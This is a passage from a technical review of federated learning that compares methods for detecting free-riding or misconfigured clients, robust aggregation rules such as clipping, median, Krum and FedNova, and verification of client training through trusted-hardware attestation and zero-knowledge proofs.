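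Recasens and colleagues varied how many epochs all honest clients spent on the canaries, but did not test changed hyperparameters on individual clients. More epochs lowered the honest clients' canary loss, and with similar data the F1 score for detecting one type of free-rider rose from 0.60 with one epoch to 0.99 with five. Since canary loss responds to the amount of training, it might also reveal a client that trains on the canaries with too low a learning rate.

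Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, proposed S2-WEF, which relies on a count that each client makes during training. At every local step, the client notes which weights in the second-to-last layer changed by more than that layer's average. It uploads the totals as a matrix along with its model. The server then takes these steps:

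1. It calculates the matrix that a free-rider would produce by copying the latest change in the global model.
2. It gives each client one score for similarity to this fake matrix and another for deviation from the other clients' matrices.
3. It divides the clients into two groups according to both scores. If the groups are not clearly separate, it flags nobody.
4. Otherwise, it examines the group further from the median. It flags the whole group if at least half of its members exceed the threshold for either score. For similarity, the threshold is the median plus five MADs.

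Nakamura tested S2-WEF on 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and free-rider strategy. In each, one of ten clients stopped training after two rounds and then sent fake updates. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 combinations and 0.86 in the other. When no client was a free-rider, however, S2-WEF wrongly flagged 8.8% of clients per round on an income dataset and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or about one honest client. Leaving out the flagged clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 90.3% to 90.1%.

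Nakamura did not test S2-WEF on wrong settings, but the way the client counts changes suggests how it would respond. A higher learning rate enlarges all the changes in a step and their average by the same factor, so the same weights exceed the average and the matrix stays nearly the same. But the matrix's entries add up over the local steps, so a client that takes ten times as many steps should have totals about ten times as high. S2-WEF might therefore reveal a wrong number of epochs or a wrong batch size.

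### Comparing what the models have learned

A server can also examine how the clients' models behave. *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) presents a debugging tool that needs no real test data. The tool generates random images and keeps up to ten on which different groups of clients agree about the class. It runs each client's model on these images and records which neurons become active. Then it leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. The suspect is the client whose removal leaves the most neurons in common.

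The faulty clients in the FedDebug experiments had wrong labels. When all of one client's labels were wrong, FedDebug found that client on every test image in all 36 configurations, which had 10 to 50 clients. With two to seven faulty clients, it was right 90.3% of the time on average, but only 50% to 80% of the time with ResNet-50 and 50 clients. Milder faults were also harder to find. When 40% of one client's labels were wrong, FedDebug found the client about 58% of the time with one type of network and 87.5% of the time with another.

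Despite its perfect score, FedDebug cannot detect whether a fault exists, because it always flags a client as faulty. It can only locate a fault that the operator has already noticed. The score also does not show that it can distinguish a faulty client from one with rare data, because the "non-IID" clients in these experiments had different amounts of data with a random mix of classes.

Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, used only the update to the final layer. Their aim was to estimate how much each client contributes, with free-rider detection as a further use. The server arranges the update as a matrix $M$ with one row per class, calculates $MM^\top$ and divides it by the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues $p_j$ of the result add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

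$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The score is high when the update affects many classes evenly and low when it affects few. It is 2.30 for an update spread evenly over ten classes and 0.69 for one spread evenly over two.

In the free-rider test, one of five clients duplicated a very small dataset until it was as large as the others'. The server flagged outliers using the median and median absolute deviation (MAD). Detection was accurate in the middle and later phases of training, but at first the server missed more free-riders and flagged some honest clients. Ukaye and colleagues report the rates only in a chart. They did not test changed hyperparameters, and the score cannot be used to detect a learning rate that only lengthens the update, because the division removes the length.

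All these detectors need individual updates or models. Their other requirements differ:

| Detector | Fault in the experiments | Labelled data on the server | Extra work for clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| attestedFL, by Al Mallah and colleagues | Invented updates | For the third test | None |
| Canary tests, by Recasens and colleagues | No training | Yes | Training on the canaries |
| Class-mix tests, by Recasens and colleagues | No training | No | None |
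| S2-WEF, by Nakamura | No training | No | Counting and uploading weight changes |
| FedDebug, by Gill and colleagues | Wrong labels | No | None |
| Entropy score, by Ukaye and colleagues | Very little data, copied many times | No | None |

An operator worried about changed settings should therefore start with update norms and upload times. They are easy to record and respond directly to the learning rate and the number of steps, whereas some of the more elaborate detectors ignore the length of the updates they compare. Ukaye and colleagues note that a simple norm check is enough to find a client that does not train at all. An attacker who knows which signals the server monitors may still keep them within the accepted range.

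### Honest clients that look suspicious

A client with rare data is the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and losing it may also harm the federation most. Ukaye and colleagues warn that scores based on similarity to the average can penalise useful updates that differ from it. Their own score has a related weakness, since a hospital that specialises in one disease would have low entropy. In Nakamura's weakest result, one honest client's matrix happened to resemble the simulated fake, which caused false alarms in one of the five runs.

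Weak hardware causes other false alarms. A slow client uploads late, as if it had run extra epochs. If the server accepts partial work at a deadline, the same client sends an update with a small norm, as if it had run too few epochs. The server should compare each client's update norm and upload time with what is normal for that client, or at least for clients with similar hardware and amounts of data.

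In their study of start times, Al Mallah and colleagues argue that wrongly removing some honest clients is less serious than missing malicious ones. But every client in their experiments had a copy of the same training data, so removing one lost no information. The argument does not hold when one hospital in a federation has the only cases of a disease.

Nakamura measured a 9.7% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10. If alarms were independent, an honest client would almost certainly trigger at least one in 80 rounds at that rate. If the operator acted only when a client triggered at least three alarms in five rounds, the chance of acting against an honest client in any given five rounds would fall to about 0.8%.

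Waiting for repeated alarms filters out random errors, but a client with rare data may still trigger the alarm every round. Pérez-Corral and Mestre (2026), in *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, address this by giving all models the same probe inputs and measuring how much each client's training changes which neurons are active. They report that this separates stable clients with different data from clients whose updates truly diverge. Comparing a client with its own past is simpler for an operator. A client with rare data usually looks unusual from the start, whereas a changed setting makes a client look different from before. This comparison fails if the setting was wrong from the first round.

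### When the server sees only the sum

Under secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter. One client adds this number to its update and the other subtracts it. If two clients have the values 3 and 5 and agree on the number 7, they send 10 and −2. The server cannot recover the original values, but the sum is still 8.

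Secure aggregation hides the norm and direction of each update, so the server cannot use any of the detectors above in their usual form. It can still record upload times, any settings and losses that clients report, and the global model's performance. The server can tell from a sudden jump in the norm of the summed updates that something is wrong, but not which client caused it.

Recasens and colleagues discuss two ways to recover some of this information. One uses two servers, one to handle the clients' identities and another to receive the updates without those identities. The second server can then reject a suspicious update, but tracking a client across rounds would also require a lasting pseudonym. This design adds one transfer between the servers per round and protects privacy only if the servers do not share their information with each other.

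The other way is group testing, in which the server sees the sums of the updates from smaller groups. With 16 clients, four rounds of splitting them into two groups of eight are enough to identify one manipulated client, provided that its effect is obvious every time. Each client gets a different four-digit binary number, and the server groups the clients by a different digit in each round, so the abnormal group in each round gives one digit of the manipulated client's number. In practice, differences in the clients' data can hide the effect, and Recasens and colleagues note that such methods are usually less accurate than inspecting individual updates. Smaller groups also give each client less privacy.

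Clients can instead use local differential privacy, adding random noise to protect their data. Recasens and colleagues found that this made both canary tests nearly useless, with F1 scores of 0.25 or less. The class-mix tests did better, but their scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.98 depending on the free-rider's strategy.

### From an alarm to exclusion

An alarm justifies an investigation but does not prove an attack. The operator can start by checking the most common and least serious explanation, except when an update is so extreme that the server holds it back at once.

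To check for misconfiguration, the operator should compare the broadcast settings with the values the client actually used, including any overrides in its local configuration file. FedDebug records each client's reported hyperparameters and response times for this purpose. If many clients trigger alarms in the same round, the most likely cause is a mistake in the broadcast settings or a software update.

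The next step is to search the client's history for the round in which the norm or upload time changed, and for anything else that changed then. New data or a new computer may explain the change. If the norm rose but the training time stayed the same, the learning rate is the first thing to examine. If both rose together, a change in the number of training steps is the more likely cause.

The server can ask a client to rerun its training from the same global model, with explicit settings and the same random seed, and compare the two updates. It can also ask for one local step at the broadcast learning rate and another at half that rate, both on the same batch. With plain gradient descent, the second update should be half as long as the first. If they are the same length, the client is not using the broadcast rate. A correct rerun does not prove that the original run was correct. That would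 take stronger evidence, such as a cryptographic proof of training.

If the problem persists, the operator can exclude the client and repair the global model. FedDebug, built by Gill and colleagues, does this by returning to the first affected round, removing the faulty client and retraining from there, which requires saved copies of the global model. Before permanently excluding the client, the operator should compare the model's accuracy on each class with and without it. The operator should readmit the client once it has corrected its settings and its updates look normal again.

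## Limiting the damage when updates are combined

Investigating an alarm takes time, and one bad update can ruin the global model in a single round. The server can limit the damage before anyone knows which client is at fault by using an aggregation rule that restricts how much any one update can contribute. Reweighting the average is not enough, because Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a client able to send any vector can dictate the result of any weighted average in which its weight is not zero. A manipulated client cannot send an arbitrary vector, but a learning rate above the stability limit can make its update large enough to outweigh all the others.

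All the rules below need individual updates, so a server that uses secure aggregation cannot apply them in their usual form. Clients could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but an attacker could then change the clipping limit too.

### Clipping long updates

Norm clipping shortens every update that exceeds a limit $C$ and keeps its direction:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

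The server then averages the updates as usual. It must first reject any update that contains non-finite values, because scaling cannot repair them.

In the quadratic example with ten clients, each honest client covers 65.1% of the distance to the optimum in a round. Suppose the tenth client's learning rate is so high that its update points directly away from the optimum, and the server clips this update to the honest length. The client's error is then 1.651 times what it was at the start of the round, and the global factor is

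$$\rho = 0.9 \times 0.349 + 0.1 \times 1.651 = 0.479$$

Cutting the error 1,000-fold now takes 10 rounds, compared with 7 without an attack. This is the worst case, since no other update of that length does more harm. With clipping, the attack causes a short delay instead of divergence, however high the learning rate. If the manipulated client is one of five hospitals, the same reduction takes 14 rounds. When honest clients make slow progress per round, a manipulated client with weight $p$ multiplies the number of rounds by at most $1/(1-2p)$, so training converges as long as $p$ is below one half.

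The server does not know the length of an honest update, but it can set the limit $C$ to the median update norm in each round, which stays within the honest range as long as manipulated clients are a minority. A fixed limit is less safe because honest updates shrink as training advances. If the error starts at 1 and $C$ stays at 0.651, a diverging client can keep the error from falling below about 0.11.

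Clipping does not help when a client contributes too little. An idle client still raises the number of rounds in the example from 7 to 8, and the model learns nothing from that client's data.

Extra local steps are a harder case because they also change the direction of an update. In the earlier example, the tenth client took ten times as many steps as the others, and its optimum lay at a distance $D$ from their shared optimum. The model settled $0.53D$ from the shared optimum instead of the correct $0.1D$. If the server clips to the median norm, the model settles exactly on the shared optimum. This reduces the error from $0.43D$ to $0.1D$, but the tenth client's data no longer affect the final model.

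The same thing happens if the tenth client is honest. As the model approaches the shared optimum, the nine clients send ever shorter updates, and the limit shrinks with them. To preserve the tenth client's proper influence, the limit would have to be at least nine times the median norm, but a limit that high lets a diverging client stop training. In this example, no limit on length protects both the model and the unusual client. Real clients never share an optimum exactly, so the median norm does not shrink to zero and the conflict is milder. Even so, an operator who raises the limit to spare unusual clients also lets manipulated ones influence the model more.

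Centred clipping limits how far an update may lie from a reference vector, such as the previous round's combined update. With a reference of zero, it is ordinary norm clipping. With a nonzero reference, it can also help with idle clients, because it moves their zero updates towards the reference if the distance exceeds the limit. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that defences based on norms assume that an attack changes the size of updates. This assumption holds for settings that are wrong enough to cause divergence.

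### Taking the middle value

For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. The trimmed mean removes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of bad clients the operator wants to tolerate.

Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter and a fifth sends 500. The mean is 100.8, but the median and the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ are both 1.1. If the fifth client sends 0 instead, the mean is 0.84, and the median and trimmed mean are both 1.0. Both rules limit the effect of undersized as well as oversized updates. In the ten-client example, where the nine honest updates are identical, both rules return exactly the honest update, and training takes 7 rounds whether the tenth client diverges or does nothing.

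Extra local steps can move a client's value to one end of the ranking, but once it is there, further steps make no difference. The median shifts by at most about the gap between neighbouring honest values near the middle. The trimmed mean can shift more, because the manipulated value pushes an honest value out of the average.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how accurate these rules can be. Suppose $m$ clients each have $s$ examples from the same distribution, and a share $\alpha$ of the clients may send anything. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, the error of the trimmed mean is at most of the order of

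$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}}$$

Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better. The first term arises because honest clients differ by chance, by about $1/\sqrt{s}$, and bad values within that range look honest. The second term is the ordinary error from limited data. The median has an additional error of order $1/s$, which matters when many clients each have little data. The proof assumes that each client sends a single gradient per round, so it does not cover drift from local steps.

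### Choosing whole updates

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares entire updates:

1. The server calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each of the $n$ clients, it adds up the distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates.
3. It applies the update with the lowest total and discards all the others.

Krum needs $n \geq 2f + 3$ clients to tolerate $f$ bad ones, so at least five to tolerate one. It discards an oversized update because that update lies far from the rest. It also discards an update that extra steps have moved far enough from the others, so the model loses whatever it could have learned from that update.

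Krum's guarantee holds only if honest updates are very similar. With ten clients and $f = 1$, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and the true gradient to be less than about a fifth of the true gradient's length. This condition eventually fails as training nears the optimum, because the true gradient approaches zero there.

An undersized update can do more harm under Krum than under FedAvg. Suppose each honest update consists of a common part of length $g$ and an individual part of length $r$, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two honest updates is then $2r^2$, while the squared distance from an honest update to an idle client's zero update is $g^2 + r^2$. When $g$ is smaller than $r$, the zero update is closest to the others, so Krum selects it and the model does not change.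 The server should therefore discard zero updates before applying Krum, or use Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so that a zero update only makes the average smaller.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan because a rule can guarantee convergence and still lead to a poor model. A rule that compares updates by their overall distance can accept one that is far off in a few parameters. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n - 2f$ updates, then removes the $2f$ most extreme values for each parameter and averages the rest. With ten clients and $f = 1$, it selects eight updates and averages six values per parameter.

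An oversized update should fail the selection. A short or moderately biased one may pass, but it is then only one value among several, and the second stage removes it wherever it is extreme. Tolerating $f$ bad clients requires at least $4f + 3$ clients in total, which is seven for one bad client and 11 for two.

FoolsGold defends against groups of attackers that share a goal. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds, compares the directions of the totals, and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction as another client's. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) notes that FoolsGold is less effective when attackers' updates vary.

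FoolsGold is badly suited to wrong hyperparameters. It reduces the weight of clients whose updates point in similar directions, so it may penalise honest clients with similar data while leaving a single manipulated client at full weight. It does not shorten an oversized update or lengthen a short one, and extra training steps that pull a client's update away from the others make that client look less suspicious. When Lachnit and Karame gave every client random settings, at least two of the four combinations with Bulyan or FoolsGold failed to converge. An attacker who adapts to a known rule can weaken any of these defences.

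### Dividing by the number of local steps

FedNova corrects one specific distortion, the extra influence of clients that take more steps. The server divides each update by the client's number of steps $\tau_k$ before averaging, then multiplies the result by the average number of steps:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \Big(\sum_j p_j \tau_j\Big) \sum_k p_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\tau_k}$$

Wang and colleagues proved that this removes the objective inconsistency. With $m$ clients, an average of $\tilde\tau$ steps per round and $T$ rounds, the smallest squared gradient norm of the true loss during training is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{m \tilde\tau T}$, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. The bound holds even if the numbers of steps change from round to round. The proof assumes that the learning rate is small and that both the noise in the gradients and the differences between clients' gradients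 are bounded.

*Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues, 2021) showed that at a constant learning rate FedNova can still converge to the wrong point when clients' data differ. Each step covers less distance as a client nears its own optimum, so dividing by the number of steps corrects too much. The table shows one client's share of the total pull when it takes 100 steps and the other nine take ten each. The correct share is 10%.

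| $\eta L$ | FedAvg | FedNova |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52% | 9.6% |
| 0.01 | 42% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1.7% |

At the highest rate, plain FedAvg comes closer to the correct share. But FedNova also helps a client that does too little work, which clipping cannot do. If one client takes a single step while the others take ten, its share at $\eta L = 0.1$ is 1.7% under FedAvg and 15% under FedNova. FedNova cannot help a client that takes no steps, and the server should leave such a client out of the average. It also does not correct a wrong learning rate, because it divides only by the number of steps.

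The step count $\tau_k$ must come from the client's training program. If the server instead calculates it from the broadcast settings, the count omits any extra epochs that a manipulated client ran, and the client keeps its excess influence. In the threat model considered here, the program is intact and counts correctly. If the reported count is wrong, through a bug or because the attacker can also change reports, the client's influence is proportional to its true number of steps divided by the reported number. A tenfold error in the count, in either direction, distorts the average as much as a tenfold error in the number of steps does under FedAvg.

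A correct but very high step count can also cause harm, because it raises the average by which the server multiplies every update. If the manipulated client takes 1,000 steps, the average is 109, and the server multiplies each honest update by 10.9. At $\eta L = 0.1$, the model then overshoots the optimum and diverges, although the same client would be harmless under FedAvg when all clients have the same data. To avoid this, the server can replace the average with the number of steps it asked for, as Wang and colleagues' framework allows. It can also limit the harm from a false count by clipping the updates after dividing them by their step counts.

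Mitra and colleagues proposed a different remedy, FedLin, in which clients use information from one another to correct each local step. With exact gradients and strongly convex losses, FedLin reaches the true optimum at a constant learning rate, however much the clients' data and step counts differ. But it relies on clients to apply individual learning rates, so an attacker who controls that setting can undermine the method.

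### What theory guarantees with several local steps

Most theory of robust aggregation assumes that every client participates and takes one local step per round. Allouah and colleagues dropped both assumptions in FedRo, which replaces the average in FedAvg with a robust rule. A rule counts as robust if, whatever the bad clients send, the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The smaller $\kappa$ is, the better the rule. If all honest updates are identical, every robust rule returns exactly that update.

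FedRo tolerates any share of bad clients below one half, provided that bad clients never exceed the number the rule is set to tolerate in any round. The error does not vanish, however. After many rounds, the average squared gradient is still of the order of

$$\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a single gradient, $K$ is the number of local steps that honest clients take, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ because their data differ. More local steps average out the noise but do not reduce $\zeta^2$. Allouah and colleagues tested this with 150 clients, of which 30 were bad in one experiment and 15 in another. Raising $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

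For the trimmed mean, $\kappa$ is proportional to the tolerated share of bad clients, so the remaining error is small if that share is small. For a slightly modified version of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that $\kappa$ is at most $6(1 + f/(n-2f))$, which is 6.75 for one bad client in ten. The bound is still 6 with no bad clients, because Krum replaces the average with a single client's update.

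The guarantee also requires small steps, with $\eta L K$ at most 1/36 if the server applies the combined update at full length. In the ten-client example, $\eta L K$ is 1. Lowering the learning rate enough to meet this condition would raise the number of rounds from 7 to 249, even with no attack. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an operator may find through testing that a higher rate works. The condition applies only to honest clients, since the rule must work with any learning rate a manipulated client uses.

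Client sampling makes it harder to choose how many manipulated clients the aggregation rule should tolerate. If ten of 100 clients are manipulated and the server picks ten clients per round, each round includes one manipulated client on average. But about 6% of rounds include three or more, which is too many for a rule set to tolerate two. In one of Allouah and colleagues' tests, with 30 bad clients among 150, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

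For 500 rounds with 15 bad clients among 150, their formula requires at least 26 clients per round and a rule that tolerates 11 bad ones to make success 99% likely. A trimmed mean would then drop the 11 highest and 11 lowest of the 26 values and average only the remaining four. Larger samples reduce this waste up to a point. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them bad, the error is already of the best possible order when the server samples 200, so sampling more adds little protection.

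### The cost with non-IID data

Robust rules treat unusual updates as suspect, so they also discard useful ones. Suppose there is no attack, but only three of ten hospitals have patients with a certain disease, and one parameter matters only for recognising it. The three hospitals send a value $u$ for this parameter and the other seven send 0. The average is $0.3u$ but the median is 0, so the model never learns the parameter. A trimmed mean gives $0.25u$ with $f = 1$ and $0.17u$ with $f = 2$, which slows learning by factors of 1.2 and 1.8. With $f = 3$, the parameter no longer moves. Allouah and colleagues warn that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives.

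*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) provides the best recent measurements. It tests eight rules for combining updates on medical data from four hospitals, six regions and six skin-lesion centres. The table shows performance without an attack when the server guards against one bad client. All rules except the first weight the clients equally. Scores are accuracy for heart disease, the percentage of comparable patient pairs ranked correctly for breast cancer, and accuracy averaged over the classes for skin lesions.

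| Rule | Heart disease (4 clients) | Breast cancer (6 clients) | Skin lesions (6 clients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, weighted by data size | 74.3 | 82.6 | 54.8 |
| FedAvg, equal weights | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Multi-Krum | Too few clients | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Krum | Too few clients | 69.0 | 23.2 |
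| Bulyan | Too few clients | Too few clients | Too few clients |

Malkani recommends centred clipping with equal weights because it performs almost as well as equally weighted FedAvg. But most operators weight clients by data size, and for them switching would lower the score on skin lesions by 5.4 points. Krum performed worst. On the breast cancer data, it selected the smallest region, which had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had selected every region equally often.

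Weighting clients by data size can make a robust aggregation rule useless. In a skin-lesion dataset, one centre has 53.4% of the images, so a weighted median always returns that centre's update. Even without an attack, accuracy at another centre was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under weighted FedAvg. When the largest centre attacked, the weighted median lost 25.1 points to the attack itself, while the unweighted median lost 3.8.

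Malkani also trained each federation without the attacking client, to distinguish the damage caused by the attack from the effect of losing that client's honest data. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, unweighted median-type rules and centred clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its data were missing and only 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack. An operator might therefore blame the rule for a drop that only correcting the client's settings can reverse. Robust rules hardly helped with four hospitals, where unweighted rules had an average accuracy of 64.1% to 65.0% under one attacker, compared with 64.3% for equally weighted FedAvg. The attacks included reversed updates, noise and wrong labels, but not changed hyperparameters.

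Non-IID data were also the main difficulty in other recent tests. In *ProDiGy* (2025), with three malicious clients out of ten, taking several local steps made robust rules more reliable when clients had similar data, but not consistently when their data differed. This fits the theory, since local steps reduce only the noise term. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) reports that non-IID data slowed convergence and increased fluctuations, and that two of the robust methods it compared failed to converge even without an attack. The newer defence proposed in *FedIDM* (2026) also performed worse as the clients' data became less alike.

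Yue and colleagues found that no existing defence was reliable against every attack, and proposed a server that switches between several rules. For wrong hyperparameters, an operator can choose more directly, because each wrong setting has a predictable effect on the update:

| Manipulation | Defence when combining updates | Cost or remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate above the stability limit | Reject non-finite values, then clip to the median norm | A short delay (10 rounds instead of 7 in the example); clients with rare data lose influence |
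| Learning rate too high but stable | Clip to the median norm, or use a trimmed mean | Honest clients with unusual data lose influence |
| Learning rate too low | Median or trimmed mean, which reduces the dilution | The client's data remain largely unused until someone corrects the setting |
| Too many epochs, or batches too small | FedNova with a fixed multiplier, then clipping | Needs a correct step count; corrects too much at high learning rates |
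| Too few epochs, or batches too large | FedNova; leave out clients that took no steps | Needs a correct step count; amplifies the noise in short updates |
| Wrong settings on several clients | Trimmed mean set for the most manipulated clients expected in any round | Discards more honest values; needs larger samples |
| Wrong settings on a client with more than half the data | A robust rule with equal weights | Lower accuracy without an attack; loses much of what the largest dataset could teach |

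## Checking that a client followed its training settings

To check which settings a client used, the operator needs evidence about the training itself. Protected hardware can sign a statement of what ran, the client can supply a cryptographic proof, or an auditor can repeat part of the training. Robust aggregation limits a client's effect on the global model but does not provide this evidence.

Complete evidence that a client followed its training settings links its uploaded update to the global model it received, the data it used, the training program and the settings themselves. A client with manipulated settings still runs the approved program on genuine data, so it passes any check that covers only the program and the data.

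### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. The hardware can also attest to the program, which means that it signs a statement of what is running. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this statement in *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a survey. Applied to one round of training, attestation works as follows:

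1. The operator publishes the hash of the approved program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
2. The server sends the client the global model, the settings and a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The client's hardware loads the program into the protected area and calculates a measurement $m$, which is a hash of the code, its configuration and its initial state.
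4. The program trains the model and writes a summary $d$ of the run, which includes the settings it used and a hash of the update.
5. The hardware signs $m$, the nonce and $d$ with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
6. The server checks the signature and the nonce, which rules out an old statement. It then compares $m$ with the published value, the settings with those it sent, and the hash with the update it received.

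Settings that never change can be part of the measured configuration, but those that the server changes between rounds, such as a falling learning rate, belong in the summary. Together, $m$ and $d$ should cover the learning rate, local epochs, batch size, number of local steps, optimiser, momentum and any clipping limit. The summary also needs hashes of the dataset and the received global model. If the protected program counts the steps itself, the server has a reliable count for FedNova.

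Many systems attest to less than this. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes an agricultural federation whose cloud machines attest to the virtual machine, its kernel, its boot configuration and the deployed program. This assures data owners that the server is running the published software. The same four measurements on a client might not cover a learning rate that the program reads from a separate file.

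Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) argue in *ExclaveFL* that a measurement at start-up is not enough, because it shows which program started but not what the program later did. In their system, the hardware signs a record after every task. The record for local training holds hashes of the code, the received model, the dataset and the resulting model. An auditor links the records and checks that each task's output matches the next task's input. Hyperparameters have no entry of their own, so an operator would have to include them in the measured code or add them as an input.

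The system reduced training speed by less than 12% across six models. With four clients on H100 graphics processors, ten rounds of training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, took 11,897 seconds with the system and 10,721 without it. Checking the records of 100 clients over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage.

Sentinel, Zhang and colleagues' remote attestation system, comes closest to what this threat model requires. It makes the learning rate, batch size and dataset read-only before training starts and includes them in the signed report. It also records the order in which parts of the program run, so extra local epochs should be visible. On Raspberry Pi computers, training took 9% to 20% longer and used less than 1% more memory, and the server verified each report in at most 6.3 milliseconds.

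The largest reports were 119 KB for one pass through 256 images. If report size keeps growing in proportion to the number of images processed, a client with 5,000 images and five local epochs would send about 12 MB per round. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that replaced the optimiser or the update, but not a changed learning rate.

### Proving the calculation without revealing the data

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The client first commits to its data and model by publishing fingerprints that hide them but prevent it from changing them later. It then writes the training calculation as equations between whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. If the equations contain a learning rate of 0.01 and the client trained at 0.1, it has practically no chance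 of producing a valid proof.

The proofs of the training steps must form a chain to cover a whole round. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), or VFT, each proof contains hashes of the model before and after the step. A shared random seed can determine the batches, and VFT combines the step proofs into one. The server can then require the chain to start at the global model, contain the prescribed number of steps and end at the uploaded model.

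The learning rate must be a public part of the statement. If it were one of the client's private values, the proof would show only that some learning rate produced the update.

Proofs of this kind are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares VFT with VeriLoRA, which proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, a method that trains a small addition to a fixed model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three older systems, zkPoT, Kaizen and ZKAudit. The paper's own system avoids most of the proving time by proving only the loss that a finished model achieves on text chosen by an auditor.

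Some federated learning systems also prove only a result. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets a federation choose the condition that each client must prove, and its basic version requires a sufficiently low loss on the client's committed data. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss check, but its proof covers only the comparison with the limit and not the calculation of the loss. The table shows what each system proves and how long it takes. The tests used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

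| System | What a valid proof establishes | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A full training run | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 600 s | 30 s |
| Kaizen | Training steps | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s per step | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | Training steps | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 328 s per step | 0.006 s |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning steps | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 s per step | Not given |
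| VFT | Fine-tuning steps and the choice of batches | Size not given | 17–31 s per step | Under 0.2 s |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | The loss on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
| PoCoFL, by George and colleagues | A sufficiently low loss on the client's data | Small model for 28 × 28 images | 80 s | 0.9 s |
| ZKP-FedEval, by Commey and colleagues | That a stated loss is below a limit | Small image network | 0.4–0.5 s | 0.3 s |

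Only the first five rows of the table concern how the model was trained, and four of them give the time needed to prove a single training step. In the opening example, a client with 600 images took 300 steps per round. Proving that round would take about three days at Kaizen's speed. At 17 seconds per step, it would take 85 minutes. An operator could ask for fewer local steps, but the model would then usually need more rounds.

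Memory is a second obstacle. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. With 13 billion parameters, the proof no longer fits on a 40 GB GPU.

Federated systems that prove local training have handled only simpler cases. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split the training calculation into parts that the client can prove in parallel, and report a total running time of about one minute. Their stated goal is to rule out parameters that a client invented, so an operator would have to make sure the proof also fixes the learning rate and the number of steps.

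A protocol may also specify the settings without proving that clients used them. In *ByzSFL* (2025), the server sends every client a learning rate and a number of epochs, but the client's proof starts from the finished update and does not cover training. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proves how similar a client's model is to a reference model but assumes that the client trained honestly. *zkFL-Health* (2025) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) prove that the server combined the submitted updates correctly, so an update trained with manipulated settings would pass.

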